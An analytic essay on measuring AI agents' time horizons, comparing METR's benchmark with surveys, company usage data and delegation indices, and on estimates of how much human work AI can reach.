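METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied the method to tasks outside METR's own suite. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and using its buttons and menus. Horizons for this kind of computer use were growing at a similar pace to those in software, but horizons for self-driving cars grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. These figures are now out of date, and the gaps may have changed.

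A short horizon in one of these fields can have causes other than a lack of coherence. The January note attributes the computer-use result partly to poor perception. An agent that misreads the screen will fail a two-minute task for the same reason as a two-hour one. The note also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, though few people would find that task hard to keep track of.

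On some benchmarks, length is a poor predictor of difficulty. Models answered questions about hour-long videos correctly more than half the time, but a video's length barely predicted how hard its questions were, and METR doubted that a time horizon was meaningful for this kind of task. The January note lists SWE-Lancer as another exception, and its author still doesn't know why price fails to predict success there.

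A horizon is unhelpful in such cases because a small change in success rate can move it a lot. Suppose that doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.1, and that an agent succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then about 17 hours. If its success rate on one-hour tasks rises to 65%, the horizon rises to about 73 hours. Someone who saw only the horizons would think the agent had become four times as capable.

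Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes that similar trends in other fields support METR's results. In a comment published by Transformer, the critic points out that people guessed many of the task times in those fields instead of measuring them, that the tasks are just as unrealistic, and that AI companies train heavily for all of these benchmarks. This is a good reason not to count each field as independent confirmation of the trend. But the guesses would have to be wrong by a very large factor, and in opposite directions, to create a 40-fold gap between software and computer use.

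### Are the tasks too clean?

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear way to tell success from failure, which much paid work lacks. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the surroundings change during the task and whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

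METR therefore replies that messiness lowers AI performance but not its rate of improvement. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but even the messiest tasks in the suite had to be ones that a computer could mark. METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The January note also acknowledges that developers can train models on any kind of task that a computer can mark. A benchmark made of such tasks will overstate performance in ordinary work unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones developers train on. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from AI companies' internal data that the overstatement is very large.

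### Too few long tasks

METR's benchmark has about 230 tasks, which take from one second to 30 hours, so a handful can determine the result for a leading model. In a March note, METR recalculated the horizons using only the tasks it has kept private. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from excluding RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the drop reflects the model's skill at optimisation problems. If so, the 12-hour figure partly reflects how many of the longest tasks were optimisation problems.

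Kwa and colleagues reply that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all models' horizons together, so the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. This argument works well for models that METR tested on the same tasks. It works less well for the recent acceleration, because the longest tasks mainly affect the newest models' horizons, and people have timed few of those tasks. The new suite has much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates, according to Newsroom America.

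### Whose time counts?

The measured length of a task also depends on who METR times. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real issues from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than expected from the maintainers' times.

If the same ratio applied to today's models, a 27-hour horizon measured in a newcomer's working time would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours in an insider's. This conversion is rough because the ratio comes from a few issues in one organisation, and the ratio could well be smaller on long tasks, where a newcomer has time to learn the system. METR also acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors.

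Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR ignored the time spent on the rest. METR says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but agrees that counting the failures would increase the estimated task lengths and therefore the horizons.

Even successful attempts vary a lot in how long they take. The March note estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest probably include many whose times came out too high by chance. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

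### The trend is firmer than the level

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several of these problems together in November. It treated human times as uncertain estimates, whereas METR had treated them as exact, and tried different ways of handling failed attempts and missing times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Any variation tried | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |
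| Include uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28 to 47% |
| Systematic error as large as the usual difference between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

With an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time stays the same because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

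An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, though the available data can't test this. If so, the hard tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and METR's estimates of the newest models' horizons would be too low. Correcting for this would show faster recent progress than METR reports.

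There is less agreement about the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. On that view, the 5.4 hours in the table would be about half an hour. A tenfold correction seems too large, because the variation already affects METR's curve, which METR fits to easy and hard tasks together. The other curves that METR tried in March often raised the 80% horizon, sometimes doubling it. The 5.4-hour figure could still be several times too high or too low.

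### From horizons to jobs

METR's results show that AI agents are completing much longer software tasks than they did a year ago. Their ranking of models is also fairly reliable, except where two models are close together. In the original study, the average correlation between different models' success across tasks was about 0.73, so a model with a much longer horizon can usually do most of what a weaker one can.

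These benchmark results can't be used to list the jobs AI can do, because an agent's horizon depends on the kind of task. Suppose two employees both do one-hour tasks all day, one writing code and the other clicking through an old insurance program. With a 27-hour horizon for coding and a slope of 0.6, an agent would succeed at 95% of the programmer's tasks. If its horizon for visual computer use were still 40 to 100 times shorter, it would succeed at only 24 to 42% of the insurance clerk's. An estimate based only on task length would give the same success rate for both jobs.

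Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. The January note points out that an agent that needs help half as often may also fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. To estimate hours saved from a horizon, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing the results. METR's benchmark runs include none of this.

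## How AI success falls with task length in ordinary work

Most work in the economy has no automatic test for success. Researchers therefore measure AI performance on it by asking people to rate AI output, studying records of real use, or tracking what happens when a company's staff give tasks to agents. The results differ on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the result with the smallest decline, AI is nearly as likely to succeed at a task that takes a person a week as at one that takes ten minutes.

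### Sixty thousand ratings

That result comes from Mertens and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT's FutureTech research group. The workers who estimated how long the study's 12,078 task instances take also rated AI answers to them.

GPT-4 first went through 18,786 O\*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. The results so far cover 6,648 of those. For each self-contained instance of a task, five models from a pool of 41 each wrote an answer of at most 700 words. A worker with experience of the job rated all five answers without being told that AI had written them.

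Workers rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% were at least 7, 50% were at least 8, and 27% were 9.

The researchers then fitted a logistic curve, as METR does, to the chance $p$ of a rating of at least 7:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10}(\text{minutes})$$

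For a ten-minute task, the right-hand side is 0.75, which gives a success rate of 68%. For a task that takes a 40-hour week (2,400 minutes), it is 0.11, which gives 53%. Stricter standards lower the curve but don't make it steeper. Over the same range, the share of answers at least as good as an average worker's falls from 58% to 42%, and the share that are better than an average worker's falls from 33% to 23%.

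### Crashing waves and rising tides

METR's tasks give a much steeper curve. At METR's typical slope, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 2, compared with 0.27 here. This table shows what each slope implies for a system that succeeds at 63% of one-hour tasks, which is the rate from the formula above:

| Length of task | Success rate at a slope of 0.27 | Success rate at a slope of 2 |
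|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 22% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 7% |

Mertens and colleagues use the term "crashing waves" for when AI success falls steeply with task length, and "rising tides" for when it falls gradually. If the fall is steep, better models shift it to longer tasks, so AI goes fairly quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding. If the fall is gradual, better models raise success on tasks of all lengths together, and workers get more warning.

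With METR's typical slope and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, success on a task of a given length would take a little over two years to rise from 10% to 90%. In the survey, the best models' success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% would take about 12 years.

A flat curve has no natural boundary between short and long work, because tasks on either side of any cutoff have almost the same success rate. With the steep curve, work could reasonably be divided so that AI does tasks of up to an hour or so and people do the rest.

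The flat curve also makes disputes about task lists and weights much less important. The reachable share would be 68% if all the work in the survey came in ten-minute tasks and 53% if it all came in week-long tasks. Dividing up jobs differently, or changing the weights of tasks within that range, could therefore change the share by at most 15 points, compared with 82 points under the steep curve.

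Lack of coherence is probably not the main reason the models fail. They failed about a third of ten-minute tasks, which are probably too short for them to lose track of a long plan. The failure rate was only 15 percentage points higher on tasks 240 times as long. But we can't tell from the survey whether it keeps rising this slowly for projects that take months, because only about 1% of the survey's tasks take longer than five days.

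Time horizons can be confusing when the curve is this flat, because ordinary work looks easier for AI than METR's tasks at a 50% success rate but harder at 80%. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, while METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, one of the best models of the period, at two hours and 17 minutes. At 80% success, even the best models in the survey never got beyond tasks of about five minutes, which is probably shorter than GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's tasks.

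The same problem affects the survey's estimate that task length at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.27, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 60% to about 66% multiplies the task length at a given success rate by ten. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

### Why is the curve so flat?

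Differences in subject matter explain little of the gap between the survey's slope and METR's. In the survey's computing and mathematical occupations, which are the most like METR's tasks, the slope is 0.29, barely steeper than average. The steepest slope among the 22 job families is 0.39, in personal care, and in half of the families the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Success rates range from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation and repair, so the kind of work matters about as much as lengthening a task from ten minutes to a week.

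METR's suite includes many tasks that take seconds, and almost certain success on those could make its curve steeper. To check this, Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data and got a slope of 1.08, which fell only to 0.99 without the shortest tasks. (Both slopes are lower than 2, perhaps because a single curve for models of very different ability is flatter than each model's own.) The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data doesn't explain the difference either, because most tasks in the survey take between one and ten hours, where METR's curve is steep.

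#### Errors in the durations

Errors in workers' estimates of task length flatten the curve because some short tasks are recorded as long and some long tasks as short. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference between 1.08 and 0.27. They consider errors that large implausible.

That may be too reassuring. About 80% of durations in the survey lie between half an hour and 25 hours, and a narrower range of lengths allows smaller errors to hide a slope. If the errors are unrelated to a task's true length, a rough calculation suggests that a median error of about 2.4 would be enough to hide it.

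For comparison, METR thinks that 80% of its experts' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, which corresponds to a median error of about a factor of 2.1. If the survey's errors were that large, the true slope would be about 0.54, which is twice the published figure but still only about a quarter of METR's typical slope. Noise is therefore probably an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

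#### A week's work in 700 words

The format of the test is probably more important. A person might need a week to design a training programme for executives, but the models got a 150-word description and wrote at most 700 words in a single reply. They didn't open files, interview anyone or discover partway through that a plan wouldn't work. The longest tasks in the survey therefore took the models about as many steps as the shortest.

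Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit may have reduced success on longer tasks, which would make the curve steeper, although 84% of answers were under 600 words, well below the limit. But short answers have fewer places for inconsistencies to appear.

They offer a model of failure to help interpret the slope. Each task has a chain of critical steps, and an AI model fails if the chain is longer than it can manage without a fatal mistake. The slope then depends on how quickly the number of critical steps grows with task length. Suppose a METR task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. If AI models are equally erratic on METR and survey tasks, the ratio of 0.27 to 1.08 implies that a survey task that takes ten times as long has only 1.8 times as many critical steps.

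On this reading, the flat curve shows that a task can take people a long time without requiring much coherence, at least when someone has already gathered the information. It is weak evidence about whether an AI system could gather the information itself and keep the work consistent for a week.

#### Acceptance and automatic tests

METR uses programs to run the AI's work and check whether it does what it should. The workers in the survey read an answer and judged whether a manager would accept it, so they could not see whether, for example, a training programme would work in practice.

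This difference could flatten the curve if long tasks have more faults that only show up later. Suppose that only 30% of answers to week-long tasks were good enough, but workers also accepted a third of the bad ones. The measured success rate would be 53%, the same as on the survey's curve. There is no direct evidence of errors on this scale. Many managers also accept reports by reading them, although they find out later if a report was wrong.

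#### Choosing the tasks

Both collections leave out part of the economy's work, in opposite ways. The survey kept tasks that AI was likely to help with, which raises its success rates and could exclude some long tasks that AI would fail. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. The new tasks get longer as models improve, so the suite's long tasks are ones that METR expected models to fail. An ordinary sample of long tasks would include some easy ones, so its curve would be flatter than METR's.

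#### Older models

All 41 models in the survey came out between June 2023 and August 2025. The best models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length, so success fell with length at nearly the same rate for both groups (slopes of 0.28 and 0.27). Success fell more steeply for large models than for small ones (0.32 compared with 0.23) because the large models' advantage was greatest on short tasks.

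If the success rate on 90-minute tasks had kept rising at the same pace after the survey's last models, it would now be about 78%. Mertens and colleagues extend the trend to 2030 and get success rates of 88 to 97%, depending on task length. They treat these rates as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But their test allowed each model only one reply, while current agents can use tools, check their work and try again, so the survey may understate how well AI systems can do the same tasks.

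### Real conversations and finished projects

Anthropic's records show people's real requests rather than invented scenarios. In the January 2026 Economic Index, Appel and colleagues had Claude judge the length of each task and whether it succeeded. For requests through Anthropic's API, success fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. That is a drop of 0.6 in log-odds between groups of tasks that probably differ in length by a factor of ten or more. The slope is therefore much closer to the survey's than to METR's.

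In the API data, the success rate fell to 50% at a task length of 3.5 hours. In the Claude.ai app, where people talk with the model over many turns, the fitted line reached 50% only at about 19 hours. Appel and colleagues suggest that users break up complex work and correct Claude as they go. If so, much of the coherence on the longer tasks comes from the user. People also bring tasks they expect Claude to complete, and Claude's ratings of its own results may be too high.

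GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test whether AI can produce finished professional work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Its tasks have a median length of four hours and require complete products such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Experts compared each AI product with one by a human professional without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under 48% of comparisons.

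The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to about 29 hours and $630. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

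Both results are over a year old and don't show what current systems can do, but they came out a month apart, so comparing them is still useful. The median project in the Remote Labor Index is about three times as long as the median task in GDPval. Tripling the length would reduce success from GDPval's 48% to about 45% at the survey's slope and 27% at METR's typical slope, both far above the 2.5% in the Remote Labor Index.

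Something other than length must therefore explain most of the gap. Many of the freelance projects require software for video, sound or three-dimensional design, and a client needs every file to work. Nearly half of the failures involved poor quality and over a third involved incomplete work. Only about 15% involved inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next, and these failures most clearly suggest a lack of coherence. GDPval's standard is also easier to meet because its experts compared products made from complete instructions, whereas a freelancer often has to work out what the client wants.

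None of the six newer models in Hong's test at Epoch AI met its standard for an employee, so a gap remains between doing well on test tasks and doing a job. But the test doesn't measure how success changes with task length.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

AI companies can observe agents using the newest models on real projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at tasks from the company's research staff. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and sorted the others by the estimated time a person would need.

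Success generally rose between January and July across these groups. But humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, and agents needed more steering as tasks got more complex. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. So agents can complete much longer tasks with a person directing them than they can reliably do alone.

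A follow-up in November counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The slope here is similar to METR's. Between the two groups, the log-odds of success fall by 0.69 in the March data and 0.46 in the October data, compared with METR's typical 0.6 for each doubling of task length. These tasks involve code, tools and many dependent steps, while the survey's tasks each required a single written reply. The similarity to METR's slope supports the view that the survey's format explains much of its flat curve, though two groups of tasks are very few for estimating a slope.

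Success also depended greatly on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve finished models. At METR's typical slope, tasks would have to be about 16 times as long to cause the same drop. Monitoring requests may be shorter, which would explain some of the gap.

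Human help can raise these success rates substantially. Agents completed 35% of the tasks in the longer group alone. If more than half of the successful tasks in that group still involved an intervention in October, that 35% would be less than half of all successes, so the total success rate would be over 70%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports and agents may need less help now.

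Researchers don't hand over a random sample of their work, either. In the September data, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. Staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The 46% figure therefore can't be applied to tasks researchers keep for themselves.

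### Do these data refute METR's horizons?

Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark. He estimates METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon he gets from OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as the one he gets from Google's.

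He estimates that the best models as of 1 September had a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. He thinks benchmark tasks are chosen because they are clear-cut and a machine can mark them, while real work is messy.

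His conclusion about real work fits other company evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists in its table of contents the findings that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved even where AI automates some components. But the size of the gap depends heavily on what he compares.

His 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and METR's measurements are lower. Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours, but that is a 50% horizon. For a model with that horizon, METR's typical slope implies an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times. Critics similarly objected that the ECI might be the wrong basis for the comparison.

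The gap is smaller again at 50% success. A line through OpenAI's two October results crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. METR's 27 hours is 12 times as long. The same line gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, fairly close to Naam's estimate, but this requires extending the line well below the shortest tasks in the two groups.

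The choice of success rate also changes how fast the horizon seems to grow:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's two groups | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's 3.6 months, but at 80% it hardly grew. Naam's finding of slow growth may therefore depend largely on his choice of 80%. That choice matters a lot for work that nobody checks, but much less when a researcher can look at the result and try again.

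#### Whose hours?

METR and OpenAI may not measure human time in the same way. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would take. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who already know the code and the project, the two sets of hours are not comparable.

In METR's small test on its own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a task that takes a researcher there 2.2 hours would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. METR's 27 hours is within that range, so familiarity with the work could alone explain the gap between the two figures at 50% success. However, the ratio comes from only a few tasks, and nobody has published a similar comparison at OpenAI.

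#### Changing choices about what to delegate

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure model improvement alone. It could overstate progress if researchers learned which tasks agents do well, or understate it if better agents encouraged them to hand over harder tasks of the same length.

A low success rate can be a sign that agents are useful. If a researcher needs ten minutes to check an agent's attempt at a three-hour task, delegating saves time on average as long as the agent succeeds more than about 6% of the time. Researchers who understand this will give agents many tasks that they will probably fail. The success rate on delegated work therefore depends on how much time a failed attempt wastes, as well as on what the agent can do. This is a serious problem for Naam's argument, because he treats the success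 rate as a measure of capability.

#### Impossible tasks

Some real requests may be impossible, for example because data are missing or because the researcher wants to fix a problem that has no solution. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but in a company's records they count as failures. They especially affect horizons measured at high success rates. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have a success rate of only 80%.

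Nobody knows what share of tasks at OpenAI were impossible. If 15% of tasks in both groups were impossible, the 80% horizon for the remaining tasks would be about 33 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap at 80% success, but even 77 minutes is only about a quarter of the 5.4-hour horizon on METR's tasks. The rest of the gap would have to come from other differences, such as whose hours are counted or how messy the work is.

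#### Is Anthropic ahead?

Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam replies that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's figure is a share of all this work, measured by human time, while OpenAI's figures are success rates on delegated tasks, so we can't compare them to tell which company's agents have the longer horizon.

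Naam is right that METR's horizons don't measure how long a task people can delegate without supervision. But differences in success rate, context and choice of task may well explain most of his very large ratios, so the internal data are weak evidence that the benchmark's results are wrong for the tasks it contains.

### What a limit on task length would cost

The slope affects the cost of keeping a system to short tasks in a way that is easy to get backwards. Take again the hypothetical economy with 50 hours of work in half-hour tasks, 30 hours in day-long tasks and 20 hours in month-long tasks. This table applies three of the curves to it, first for a system that may only do tasks of up to an hour and then for one that may try everything:

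| Source of the curve | Hours reached with a one-hour limit | Hours reached without a limit | Share lost because of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | 33 | 59 | 45% |
| OpenAI's researchers, October 2026 | 36 | 47 | 22% |
| METR's typical slope, 27-hour horizon | 48 | 74 | 35% |

With the flat curve, the system loses little work to difficulty with long tasks, but a rule against attempting them removes almost half of what it could do, because it would have succeeded at long tasks nearly as often as at short ones. With the curve from OpenAI's researchers, the rule removes less because agents working alone would fail most of the longer tasks anyway. The month-long tasks are longer than nearly all the tasks in the data behind these curves, and they matter most in the first row, where they provide 10 of the 59 hours.

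## Estimates of the share of work within reach

Published estimates of how much work AI can reach range from 2.5% to about 80%. The researchers disagree less than this range suggests, because they count different things and define "reach" differently.

Several of the figures start from exposure ratings. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rates tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) weights those ratings by pay. Other figures depend only on whether people could do the work from home. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) classifies whole jobs this way, and Matthew Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI classifies single tasks. The strictest figure comes from *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño,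 2026), which introduces the Agent Delegability Index, built to measure how much work people could hand over to AI agents.

| Source | What it counts | Weight | What "reach" means | Who judged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart study | Remote O\*NET tasks | All tasks equal | A person needs eight hours or less | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 80% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Answers to written tasks that AI might speed up | All answers equal | A manager would accept the answer unedited | Workers in the occupation | 60% |
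| Eloundou and colleagues | All O\*NET tasks | Core tasks count double | A chatbot could halve the time | Annotators and GPT-4 | About 15% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | All O\*NET tasks | Core tasks count double | A chatbot or software built on one could halve the time | Annotators and GPT-4 | 47–56% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | US labour income | Pay | Exposed to automation | Same exposure ratings | 40% |
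| Dingel and Neiman | US jobs | Employment (or pay) | People could do the whole job at home | The researchers, from worker surveys | 37% (46% of pay) |
| Epoch AI | All O\*NET tasks | All tasks equal | People could do the task remotely | GPT-4o | 34% |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | World employment | Importance, frequency and employment | An agent could do substantial parts | Two Claude models | 35.2% |
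| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | World employment | Importance, frequency and employment | An agent could do the whole task | Two Claude models | 2.5% |

The hypothetical accountant's 60-hour monthly close would count as within reach in some of these rows but not others. The accountant could do it from home, and software built on a language model might halve the time. An agent could reconcile the bank accounts, so the close is partly delegable. But a person would probably still review the result, so it isn't fully delegable, and it takes far longer than eight hours.

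Only the Apart study's figure is about task length, and the study did not test whether AI can do the tasks. Mertens and colleagues based their figure on AI output, but only on written answers. Anthropic's "effective AI coverage" comes closest to measuring the share of work within reach because it combines success rates with working time, but only for one occupation at a time.

### Exposure and remote work as outer limits

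Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups. A task has no exposure if a language model would save little time or lower the quality. It has direct exposure if a chatbot alone could cut the time by at least half at the same quality, and indirect exposure if doing so would require additional software. About 15% of tasks have direct exposure. Including indirect exposure raises the share to 47% according to human raters and 56% according to GPT-4.

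An exposed task may still need a lot of human work. If half of all working hours went to exposed tasks and AI halved the time each one took, people would still need 75% of their present hours to do the same work.

Exposure is a useful outer limit because AI that can do a task alone can usually also halve the time a person spends on it. But the limit applies only to the technology the raters had in mind. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give the example of reconciling a bank statement with a ledger. A chatbot saved little time on this, but an agent with access to both systems can do all of it.

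The ratings are also less reliable than their wide use suggests. The annotators were people who reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, not workers in the occupations, and they mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. On direct exposure they agreed with GPT-4 for 81% of tasks, but two raters who each marked a random 15% of tasks as exposed would agree on about 75%. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for direct exposure. It was 0.65 for direct and indirect exposure combined, so the broader figure has better support.

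The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, interprets these ratings as shares of work that AI could perform. It concludes that AI could do 90 to 99% of the work, with minimal oversight, in jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment. Halving the time a task takes is a much weaker condition than doing nearly all of it with minimal oversight. Eloundou and colleagues found in their trial ratings that AI could do the core or nearly all of the work in most tasks that met the 50% threshold, which partly supports the Penn Wharton interpretation. But they presented exposure as a measure of potential impact that doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

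The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates, weighting by pay, that 40% of labour income is exposed, almost twice an earlier estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. It then assumes that the same share of GDP is exposed.

The share of US work that can be done remotely, about a third, is another outer limit on what AI systems without a body could do. Dingel and Neiman used survey answers to rule out jobs that people can't do at home, for example because most workers are outdoors every day. They counted the remaining 37% of jobs as remote. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, they see this figure as an upper bound.

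Barnett's 34% is close to this figure, but it is a share of tasks and doesn't describe the same work. The five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations. Barnett suggests that the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job from home. A doctor can hold appointments by video, for instance, but may give worse care.

Dingel and Neiman also warn, in a column for the economists' network CEPR, that the share of jobs people can do at home is not a share of output, because those jobs and the rest depend on each other. The figure is also a generous upper limit on the work AI can do, since remote work includes year-long projects as well as five-minute replies. The Apart study's 80% applies only to remote tasks, and combining it with Barnett's share implies that about 27% of all O\*NET tasks are both remote and no longer than eight hours.

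### What people could hand over to an agent

The Agent Delegability Index has four levels, which assume the AI agents publicly available in October 2026:

- no meaningful role, where the agent can't do or speed up any substantial part of the task;
- augmentation, where a person does the task with the AI's help at each step;
- partial delegation, where the agent does substantial parts alone, but a person has to do at least one essential step or check the work;
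- full delegation, where a person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rated all 18,796 task descriptions in O\*NET. Their ratings differed for about a third of the tasks, and the index uses the lower rating in those cases. Applied to employment in 146 countries, these ratings classify 35.2% of work as at least partly delegable and 2.5% as fully delegable. In the United States, where more people work in offices, 51.9% of work is at least partly delegable.

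Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño call these shares of "task time", but their weights don't account for how long a task takes. Each weight is the task's importance multiplied by its frequency category, numbered from one to seven. An hourly task therefore counts at most seven times as much as an equally important yearly one, though it could occur over a thousand times as often. The weights may still rank tasks sensibly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a similar product of importance and frequency, and its ranking of core tasks correlated significantly with estimated time in 575 of 876 occupations.

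The estimate depends more on the choice of rater than on the task weights. Weighting all tasks within an occupation equally raises it from 35.2% to only 38.6%, while using Haiku's ratings alone raises it to 51.4%. The prompt's wording also matters. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 38% as at least partly delegable under a neutral prompt and 57% when the prompt described it as a coding agent with tools.

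As a check, a group led by Jiménez Londoño rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. The group chose the same level as the models for 71% of tasks, and its ratings were closer to Sonnet's neutral answers than to Sonnet's answers as a coding agent. But the group put 50 tasks at full delegation, 42 of which the models had put at partial delegation. The disagreement was mainly about whether someone still has to check the agent's work. The sample isn't weighted by employment, so one task in six is not an estimate for the whole economy. But that share suggests that 2.5% could be several times too low for an employer willing to accept unchecked work.

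#### What keeps a person involved

The models also recorded four barriers to delegation. A task may require physical presence, a legally accountable person, trust built face to face, or access to systems and places that an agent wouldn't normally reach. The need for physical presence affects 72 to 94% of the weighted work in manual and service jobs. In office jobs, access is the most common barrier, at 64 to 74%.

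Clerical work has the fewest accountability problems and is most often fully delegable. The models classed more than two thirds of the work of coding and proof-reading clerks as fully delegable. Managers' work is often partly delegable but hardly ever fully, because someone has to make the decisions.

Some of these barriers are easier to remove than others. An employer can give an agent a password, but the law may have to change before the agent can sign an audit. The four barriers don't include incoherence, so the index doesn't measure how much more work people could delegate if agents were better at keeping track of long tasks.

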